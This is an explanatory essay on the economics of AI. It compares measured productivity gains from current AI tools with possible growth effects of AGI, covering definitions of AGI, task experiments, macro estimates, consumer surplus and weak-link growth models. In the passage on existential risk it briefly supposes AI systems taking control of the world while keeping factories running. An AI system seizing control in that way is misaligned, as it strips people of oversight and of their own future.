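# Economic Gains from Today's AI and the Long-Run Effects of AGI

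## What is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) already writes software, handles customer queries and drafts documents for many firms, and economists try to measure how much this adds to output. The companies behind the strongest models aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. AGI might make economies grow much faster, but some researchers think it might also cause human extinction or make people permanently lose control of their future. Anyone who invests in, regulates or studies AI therefore eventually faces the question of whether the gains from existing AI matter more than the effects of reaching AGI.

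In August 2026, on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the analyst Ben Reitzes asked Jensen Huang, the chipmaker's chief executive, what would happen to demand for chips if AI began to improve itself and OpenAI reached AGI by the end of the year. Huang replied that demand would rise further, but that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI" and the milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". He pointed instead to the useful work AI now does and the "profitable tokens" it generates (tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write, and that AI companies charge for), and said more computing power would mean more of them. Less than two weeks later, Huang declared on X that AGI had arrived in the form of OpenAI's new model Astra, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

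Huang introduced his measures as what matters "for the industry", a qualifier that is easy to miss. They are a sensible answer to a shareholder's question about chip sales, but they give everyone else little information.

Others think that AGI, or what comes soon after it, decides everything else. In *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, the blogger thezvi argued that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without a good plan even for one that shares human aims. Still others reject the term AGI altogether. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, think it mostly serves the people raising money on it.

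Huang was talking about revenue and thezvi about who gets to control the future, so they may not disagree.

### What counts as AGI

The most quoted definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition is based on paid work, a system that meets it is almost certain to have a large economic effect. That effect could still be limited or delayed, because a system can outperform workers and still cost more than they do, and firms take years to reorganise. The definition also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, or whether manual work counts.

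Microsoft needed a firmer definition of AGI because its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to lapse once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows changes in the wording. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profit due to them, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder, the contract kept the language about outperforming humans and added the profit test. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to be the end of the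 clause.

The profit test shows how much the comparison depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means $100 billion of profit, then it is simply a lot more of what current AI already does, and there are no longer two different things to compare. (For scale, Nvidia took in $96 billion of revenue, not profit, in a single quarter of 2026.) The test would also misclassify some systems. A very good coding assistant might pass, and a system that could do nearly anything might fail if competition between labs pushed its price down to cost. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave the industry "kind of like Uber and Lyft", which earn money without being as profitable as Google or Apple.

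Most researchers define AGI by what a system can do, without reference to money. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists several such definitions. One, from 1997 writing on international security, requires systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Google DeepMind's researchers proposed five levels in 2023, beginning with "Emerging", so under their scheme AGI does not arrive on a single day. Another definition requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, turned that idea into a ten-point list, which Roytburg describes. It includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video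 game within hours.

Some definitions of AGI are narrower. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines it as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. By the post's own account, this leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. Huang's definition, given on a podcast in March, was an AI that creates a business worth a billion dollars. R&D World reported that the business could be a viral app that then "kind of dies away", and that Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

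Because so many definitions are in use, people reach opposite verdicts on the same generation of models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Halperin, using the well-educated adult as the standard, said "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding". One Useful Thing's verdict on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, estimated in August that the company was about 80 percent of the way to AGI, but Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) observed that no scale exists for checking that figure.

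An exchange in November shows why the choice matters. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematical problem, together with the company's AI, Claude. Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that there was still no car able to drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*). Both had their facts right. For an economist, the driving may matter more than the theorem, because AI that can do anything on a computer but can't drive, lift or nurse leaves a large part of the economy running at human speed. Someone worried about extinction could reasonably give more weight to the theorem, since AI with great skill at software, science and persuasion might be dangerous long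 before any robot can fold laundry. AGI that transforms growth could therefore arrive years before or after AGI that threatens survival.

AGI here means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, regardless of who profits from it. Current AI means the models and agents in use in 2026, plus improvements to them that fall short of AGI.

### Levels, growth rates and survival

The gains can be measured in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year, or in total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. The two measures can diverge, as they do with AI investment. NVIDIA expects the five largest cloud companies to spend nearly $800 billion on capital in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. A data centre adds to its country's GDP in the year it is built, whether or not it is later put to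 good use. TFP rises only if the economy produces more from the labour and capital it has.

The textbook accounting runs as follows. Write *g* for a growth rate and α for the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, about a third in the standard examples. Then

growth of output = *g*(TFP) + α × *g*(capital) + (1 − α) × *g*(labour).

If AI raises TFP by 1 percent, output immediately rises by 1 percent. But a richer economy also saves and invests more, and once capital has caught up, the total gain is 1/(1 − α) percent, or about 1.5 percent if α, capital's share of income, is one third. Two economists who agree about AI's effects can therefore publish different headline numbers if one reports TFP and the other reports GDP.

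Neither measure captures much consumer surplus, which is the most users would pay for a product minus what they do pay. Someone who would pay up to $40 a month for a chatbot but uses the free version gains $40 a month, and almost none of that gain appears in GDP.

The most important distinction is between a level effect and a growth effect. A level effect is a one-time rise in output that persists but does not change the later growth rate. A growth effect changes the growth rate itself, so it compounds. An economy growing at 2 percent a year is 2.69 times its original size after 50 years. With a one-time gain of 1.6 percent from AI and the same 2 percent growth, it would be 2.73 times its original size. If AI instead raised growth to 3 percent, it would be 4.38 times.

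A gain of 1.6 percent is still worth having, since it comes to $480 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. It leaves the economy 3.6 percent larger after the first year, compared with 3 percent under the growth effect. By the end of the second year the growth effect has produced the larger economy, and it stays ahead from then on.

People's expectations for AI lie between these cases. In a survey Halperin helped to run, of groups ranging from the general public to AI researchers, most respondents expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. Nobody could tell early on whether that half point was permanent, because a level effect takes time to arrive and looks like faster growth while it does. A one-time gain of 10 percent spread over 20 years adds just under half a point a year, then stops. For two decades the statistics would look almost the same as under a true growth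 effect, but after 50 years the economy would be 2.96 times its original size, compared with 3.44 times if the half point were permanent.

The highest predictions come from some company leaders. Roytburg mentions that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have talked of growth of 5 or 10 percent a year or more. Fifty years of growth at 10 percent would make an economy about 117 times larger.

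Existential risk, the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, doesn't fit on this scale. In the scenarios behind 2.73, 4.38 and 117, people are alive in year 50 and only their wealth differs. Extinction would leave no year-50 economy to compare, and the loss would include everything after year 50 and all the things GDP never counted. Existential risk is also a probability, whereas the gains are amounts. Comparing them requires a judgment about how much extinction risk a given gain is worth, and that judgment rests on ethical assumptions that growth statistics can't supply.

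Humanity could suffer a permanent loss while the economy grows. If AI systems took control of the world and kept the factories running, measured output could grow at 10 percent a year indefinitely, even though people had lost their future.

### Four questions that people run together

"Does today's AI matter more than AGI?" can mean at least four things: which effect is larger, whether one is evidence about the other, whether one causes the other, and which deserves the next dollar or hour of attention. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, though people on every side argue as if it did.

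The 50-year example compares the size of the two effects, and a growth effect, if there is one, is easily the larger. That doesn't show whether AGI is near, and the evidence on that question may have little to do with what AI contributes today. Halperin looks at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If investors expected much faster growth, they would expect higher returns everywhere, and his rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, and he attributes some of the rise to spending on data centres. He also cites the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Halperin reads this as disappointment. He may be right, but yields also fall when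 frightened investors buy Treasuries, and he suggests that existential or cybersecurity risk could lead them to do so. Bond prices may therefore reflect expectations about AGI without making clear whether investors expect too little growth or too much danger.

Revenue from today's AI, unlike bond yields, might help bring AGI about. Nvidia has put nearly $50 billion into the leading AI labs, and the labs' customers help pay for the next generation of models. Present gains could therefore hasten AGI even if they were tiny beside its effects, and even if we could learn nothing from them about what it would be like. Whether hastening AGI is good depends on how dangerous it is, which is a separate question from how much money AI makes. Tokens can sell at a profit whatever their buyers do with them. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*, a reply to the earnings call, makes the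 point with scams, which are common because they are profitable.

The practical question is where to spend the next dollar, and the size of the effects helps least in answering it. Suppose the effects of AGI are a thousand times larger than anything current AI will ever do. If another million dollars would make no difference to how AGI turns out, but would help ten clinics use software that works now, the clinics should get it. If the million would instead reduce the chance of a catastrophe by some very small amount, it may well be better spent on that, even if current AI were adding several percentage points to annual growth. In both cases the choice depends on how much difference the extra money makes, which neither Nvidia's revenue nor the size of the stakes measures.

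## How much today's AI adds to the economy

Economic gains from AI start when people use it to do tasks faster or better. These gains reach national output only if people use the saved time productively, and they are significant only if many people do so. Economists have decent evidence about AI's effects on individual tasks, but much weaker evidence about how people use the saved time and how many use it productively.

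### What the task experiments found

One of the clearest results comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality.

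There are more studies of programming, and they disagree more. Cui and colleagues analysed randomised trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that developers with an AI tool completed 26 percent more pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for approval). The economist Alex Imas, who reviews this literature in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, notes that the success rate of software builds also fell by about 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra activity may have been trial and error.

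In METR's trial in early 2025, by contrast, AI slowed developers down. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

When METR repeated the experiment with late-2025 tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, returning developers finished about 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 percent faster. Both margins of error included zero. METR doesn't trust these numbers, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. One participant avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore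 missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

The longest study of a single company is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief asked staff to double their pull requests within a year. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, and the firm roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The researchers regard the firm, which set no limit on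 AI use, as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Gains outside programming are patchier. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, gave 50 designers and 50 product managers three small jobs, such as turning a social media page into a dark version, and let half of each group use an AI design tool. Among people who finished the jobs, those with AI took about 20 percent less time. Most of that came from the product managers, and professional designers as a group showed no significant saving. (All four researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool, so one would expect any bias to favour a larger effect.)

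Some trials find almost no gain from AI. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes an industrial trial in which robotics developers using agents matched or beat unaided work on both trial days for only one task. The researchers had expected more because a language model had managed key steps of the same work in their earlier tests. They attributed much of the shortfall to the developers' inexperience with agents. Gains were much larger in a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, where radiologists with AI support did 44 percent fewer readings and the programme found 29 percent more cancers.

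Saving workers time may not raise output. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly gave AI tools to some of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Those who used the tools spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours, but Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the quantity or mix of their tasks. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) estimated that AI cuts working time in South Korea by 3.8 percent. They found that workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job, and that the time a worker saved had almost no correlation with any change in that worker's output.

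Perhaps the most sobering data come from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys to official records for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI should help. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Humlum told Fortune (2025) that most earlier research had studied the occupations where AI saves the most time. Pay and hours aren't the same as output, though, and the records end before capable agents arrived.

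People's own estimates are much higher than these. Respondents to a May 2026 METR survey thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff, who know about the developers who misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### From one task to the whole economy

Economists scale task savings up with a formula that Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, used in 2024. The idea behind it is that if a task makes up 1 percent of the economy's costs and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.1 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.1 percent. Adding up over all the tasks AI affects gives

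The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) from AI equals the share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI, multiplied by the share of those tasks that AI can do profitably, the cost saving, and the labour share.

"Exposed" means that AI could do the task or noticeably speed it up. The calculation includes the labour share because AI in this model saves labour but doesn't make equipment and buildings cheaper, and these are part of any task's cost.

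With Acemoglu's inputs, tasks exposed to AI produce $20 of every $100 of GDP. AI is worth using on 23 percent of those, or $4.60. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of that, or $2.46, and AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost, or 66 cents. TFP is therefore 0.66 percent higher after ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also in 2024, started from $60 of exposed tasks, of which $30 is worth automating. Labour accounts for $17.10 of the $30, and a 40 percent saving on that comes to $6.84, so TFP is 6.8 percent higher after ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs.

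| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Most of the tenfold gap comes from how much of the economy AI touches. Multiplying the top two rows gives 4.6 percent of GDP for Acemoglu and 30 percent for Aghion and Bunel, a factor of 6.5. The savings where people use AI matter less, and the labour share hardly matters. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, three somewhat more optimistic guesses are enough to produce the gap, without an extreme value in either estimate.

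Once capital has adjusted to the higher TFP, as in the earlier growth accounting, output would be about 1 percent higher using Acemoglu's inputs and about 10 percent higher using Aghion and Bunel's. In a $30 trillion economy, those gains are roughly $300 billion and $3 trillion a year. Acemoglu concluded that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026) contrasts this conclusion with Brynjolfsson's talk of massive gains.

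Two of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. He took the 20 percent from ratings of what the language models of 2023 could speed up, before agents could carry out long pieces of software work. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to build a custom system for each use. Multiplying the two, he expected AI to be worth using on 4.6 percent of the economy after a decade. American workers already use AI in just under 6 percent of their working hours, according to a San Francisco Fed analysis described in Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*. This isn't quite the same quantity as his 4.6 percent, since people also use AI in hours when it saves them nothing. Still, with use already this high, AI seems unlikely to be worth using for less than 5 percent of the work by 2034.

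Aghion and Bunel's 30 percent is still a long way off. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found people using AI across many occupations and tasks, which supports a high figure for exposure. But in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it, even though they do very similar work. The rest may not have started yet, or may have tried it and found it not worth the trouble.

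Despite the speed of AI progress, Acemoglu's 27 percent cost saving still looks reasonable for most work, perhaps generous, though it may now be too low for software. It averages two early experiments, one on writing and one on customer support. Newer results can be compared with it by converting output gains into labour savings. A worker who does 15 percent more per hour needs 13 percent less labour for the same work, and by the same calculation the 26 percent gain in pull requests becomes a 21 percent saving. Doubling pull requests would save 50 percent, but only if the extra ones were worth as much as the old ones and nobody had to review them.

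The formula also misses some gains because it counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work. US executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) said AI helps mainly by letting them develop new products and reach customers, rather than by cutting costs. If AI speeds up research, it could change the growth rate, whereas the cost savings in this formula raise only the level of output and stop adding to growth once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable. But the formula can overstate gains too, because it treats every saved hour as extra output or lower cost, and the Korean workers used theirs to rest. Newer estimates haven't narrowed the range. A similar formula in the 2030 scenarios of Korinek and co-authors gives 0.7 to 13.4 percent.

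### What the American statistics show so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that data-centre investment had risen sharply and AI adoption was growing fast, but that AI had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far. They did most of their analysis in June 2026. They expect large and lasting effects eventually.

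Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how it is measured. *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), an article about a Fed paper on the Chinese finance site 金融界, reports that more than 40 percent of American workers use AI at work, but only about 10 percent do so every day. About 20 percent of firms use AI according to the Census Bureau's survey, while other surveys put the share at 58 to 78 percent, depending on their wording, samples and weighting. Firms tend to use AI in a few functions, such as IT and marketing, and relatively rarely in research and development, where it might contribute most to long-run growth.

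Productivity figures changed enough during 2026 to shift some economists' views of AI's effect. In February, Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* estimated that output per hour had grown by about 1.9 percent in 2025, just below its long-run average. Revised official data then showed growth of 2.8 percent over one year. Imas and Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, took the revision as a sign that AI had begun to show up in the national totals. Carollo and colleagues later attributed the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

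The newest data slightly support Carollo and colleagues. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the same quarter, according to the government's revised estimate. If AI were already a large part of productivity growth, that growth should have picked up as more people used AI, and it hasn't. But one year's figure is noisy, and other factors affect it too. For example, tighter immigration policy raises average output per hour by removing workers from low-productivity industries.

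Comparing industries removes some of that noise. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, sorted industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the trend in each group has been fairly steady, with no visible break when AI arrived. Soto and colleagues suggest that gains on single tasks get lost when other steps slow the work down. The doubled load on code reviewers is one example.

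The San Francisco Fed's researchers estimate that AI has so far added perhaps 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. That gain is nontrivial, but small enough that ordinary revisions to the data could obscure it.

Some economists expect a delay of this kind whenever a general-purpose technology arrives, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Firms spend staff time on learning and reorganising, and statisticians count that time as labour used but mostly don't count the resulting know-how as output. Measured productivity therefore dips or stalls first and rises later. The three economists estimate that correcting for this in the case of computer hardware and software makes the level of TFP 15.9 percent higher than in the official measure. The J-curve may well describe AI, but a technology with a large delayed effect produces the same flat statistics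 in its early years as one with a small effect, so flat productivity doesn't show that a rise is coming.

### How much growth comes from building data centres

AI has a much more visible effect on GDP through construction. Furman estimated that spending on data centres and related capital accounted for about 90 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates the contribution because it doesn't subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, half of it on imported chips. Investment rises by $100 million, but GDP rises by only $50 million because it excludes goods produced abroad. Carollo and colleagues estimate that imports do make up roughly half of data-centre spending. When Soto and colleagues made a similar correction, AI-related investment still added meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but the amount varied a lot from quarter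 to quarter as imports surged.

This spending is not evidence that AI makes anyone more productive. According to San Francisco Fed research cited by Mint, the underlying productivity gain is close to zero once the effect of the investment is removed.

Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. Morgan Stanley expects the large cloud companies and their smaller rivals to spend $946 billion on capital in 2026, $1.66 trillion in 2027 and $1.77 trillion in 2028, according to 金融界. (NVIDIA's lower forecast covers only the five largest.) Spending would rise by about $700 billion in 2027 but only about $110 billion in 2028, so most of the boost to growth would disappear even as spending reached a record. Forecasters already expect US growth to slow from 2.6 percent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in 2027, partly because AI investment will grow more slowly, according to The Business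 Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*.

Shortages could make the slowdown start sooner. Carollo and colleagues point to queues for grid connections and to some gas turbines, which now take more than five years to deliver, up from two.

### What buyers pay for AI

Revenue from customers is better evidence of AI's value than spending on construction, because a firm that pays $1 million for AI presumably expects at least $1 million of benefit from it. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) compares the $30 to 40 billion that firms spent on generative AI in 2025 with more than $300 billion of spending by the largest cloud companies on data centres, chips and power. These numbers are rough, since they come from an opinion piece by someone who runs an AI company. Consumers worldwide paid about $14.2 billion in the same year. Business and consumer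 spending together come to about $50 billion, though the two figures may overlap.

These totals must already be out of date, since Carollo and colleagues describe the revenue of AI model companies as growing extremely fast, enough to make up a noticeable part of the software industry's output by mid-2026. The sixfold gap between the cloud companies' investment and the $50 billion or so that customers paid also looks worse than it is, because data centres last for years and the cloud companies use some of them for other things. But most of the gap still depends on investors' hopes about future customers.

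Revenue is also an imperfect lower bound on value, because it reflects what buyers expect, and buyers can be wrong. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) suggests a good deal of disappointment. The executives that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed were more positive, but the gains implied by their firms' revenue for 2025 were only about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. An executive could easily overlook a gain of 0.4 percent. The surveyed executives expected the effect to roughly double in 2026, but they already thought the gain was larger than measured, much as METR's developers did.

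### What GDP leaves out

GDP misses most of the consumer surplus from free chatbots, so Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure it directly. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money, which they drew at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount they estimated a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average value per user. In March 2026 it was $124.50 a month. The total is then

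$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = about $172 billion a year.

Collis and Brynjolfsson earlier estimated the consumer surplus from AI at $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion of US revenue, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The latest update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, gives $183 billion for July 2026, up 58 percent in a year. All of the increase since March came from additional users, while the average value per user fell slightly. New users may value AI less than the early ones did, but rapid improvement in the models still didn't raise the average.

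The estimated value is also spread very unevenly across users. The median user in March would have given up AI for a month for about $11. If everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be only about $16 billion, so nearly all of the estimated surplus belongs to a minority who value AI highly. Their valuations are also the hardest to measure. The calculation counts no value above $500, and 12 percent of respondents turned down even that, which makes the total too low. On the other hand, the offers were hypothetical, and people often demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. A study that paid people and actually cut off their access would be a better test.

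The $183 billion is about 0.6 percent of a $30 trillion economy, close to the roughly $200 billion that Acemoglu's 0.66 percent TFP gain would be worth before any extra capital. On these estimates, households already get about as much from AI each year, mostly outside GDP, as he expected the whole economy to gain in TFP over a decade. Adding the two figures would count some benefits twice, because nearly half of the survey's users also use AI for work and some of what they value is help with their jobs. A forecast of small GDP gains is still compatible with a large benefit to users.

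GDP is least accurate at measuring the benefits of AI in household work. About half of American adults said in a 2025 survey that they used AI outside work, mostly to find information and to write. Someone who fills in a tax form with a chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300 gets the same finished form and keeps the $300. GDP falls if they save the money and stays about the same if they spend it on something else, so it doesn't reflect their gain in either case. GDP also misses the benefit of the rest that Korean workers took on the job.

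Estimates of AI's value to its users can also miss some of its downsides. In a mid-2026 study described in iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI for either two weeks or a single day. Most of them used it mainly for productivity, yet the researchers detected no change in how long they worked each day. Those who gave it up for two weeks reported being slightly less lonely and seeing more people in person, partly because they asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. The effect was small and a fifth of the participants dropped out, so the evidence is weak. Still, people who would want $124 to give up a chatbot for a month may not be considering the conversations with other people that it replaces.

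## What AGI could add beyond improving today's tools

AI will keep improving whether or not anyone builds AGI, so the value of AGI is the difference between a future with it and a future with much better versions of today's assistants and agents. Comparing AGI with a world without AI would include gains that ordinary progress was going to bring anyway. For example, if better tools alone made the economy 10 percent larger by 2045 than it would be without AI, and AGI made it 50 percent larger, AGI would have added about 36 percent to the economy that better tools would have produced.

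### A world of tools and a world of agents

Tobias Sytsma (2025) of the research organisation RAND tried to put numbers on this difference in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*. In the future Sytsma calls Tool World, AI can only help people, and it raises output only by making researchers more productive. A researcher with AI tools comes up with 10 to 90 percent more ideas than one without. In Agent World, AI systems do jobs on their own, including research, and firms get more of them by buying more computing power. Write *K* for physical capital, *A* for the level of technology and α for capital's share of income. Then

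output in Tool World = *K*^α × (*A* × people)^(1 − α)

output in Agent World = *K*^α × (*A* × (people + ω × agents))^(1 − α)

where ω is the number of human workers one agent can replace, between 1 and 10. The plus sign matters most here. It makes an agent a perfect substitute for a person, so the workforce can grow as fast as firms install chips. In Tool World the workforce grows only with the population, at well under 1 percent a year.

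Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045, each time with different random values for the uncertain inputs. Growth averaged 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average 3.55 times the size of the Tool World one, but a few extreme runs pull that average up a lot. Median growth in Agent World was 4.6 percent, and an economy growing at that rate for 20 years would end up only about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2.0 percent.

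Most of the variation between runs comes from two inputs, the number of agents a given amount of computing power can support and the share of its income a society spends on computing. Sytsma's highest value for the first input is a thousand times the lowest, and the report labels this input highly speculative. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World's agents were so few and inefficient that Tool World grew slightly faster.

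Growth was also barely higher than in Tool World when agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but it was at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045 when they made up 90 percent or more.

Tool World is a poor stand-in for current AI. Its economy is only 3 percent larger in 2045 than it would be without AI, partly because Sytsma leaves out the direct savings on tasks such as customer support and programming. But even if Tool World alone gained the 10 percent that follows from Aghion and Bunel's inputs, the average gap would shrink only from 3.55 times to about 3.2. A bigger problem is that agents already do long software tasks, so the 2026 economy has a little of Agent World in it. Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes and expects reality to fall between them.

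Agent World also generously assumes that its agents are safe, that people share in what the agents produce, and that the workers they replace find something else to do without disruption. Its most important assumption is that an extra agent is always as useful as an extra person. If some work still needs people, a billion agents will spend much of their time waiting for people to do it.

### Why free software would make the US only 2 percent richer

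If 2 minutes of a 100-minute trip are spent at a toll booth, removing the booth shortens the trip to 98 minutes, and no improvement to the booth can save more time. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, thinks economies work in much the same way. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he asks what would happen if the United States had an infinite supply of software. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so Americans would be about 2 percent richer.

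Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the general version in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat output as the product of many tasks, all of them necessary, and call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily an economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of the others. If the price of one task rises by 1 percent relative to another, people use about σ percent less of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, they cut back by less than the price has risen, so they spend a larger share of their income on the tasks that remain scarce.

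If AI does some tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where *s* is the share of all spending that went to those tasks beforehand. When σ is 0.5 the outer exponent is 1, and the formula is the same as the toll-booth calculation. A task that takes up 2 percent of spending uses 2 percent of the economy's resources, so making it free can release only that much. The table shows how many times larger the economy becomes.

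| Share of spending on tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (all cognitive work, roughly) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Unlimited free cognitive work, which is close to what many people mean by AGI, would make the economy only 19 percent larger if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, even though cognitive tasks now take a third of spending. The enormous gains come from automating the last few percent of tasks. Once machines can do every task, only the supply of machines limits output, and machines can build more machines.

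The table also shows how much depends on σ, which economists don't know well. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 and note that estimates fall both below and above 1. At 0.75, free cognitive work would more than triple output. At 1 or above, free supply of any single task would make output infinite. That seems absurd, which is one reason to think σ is below 1.

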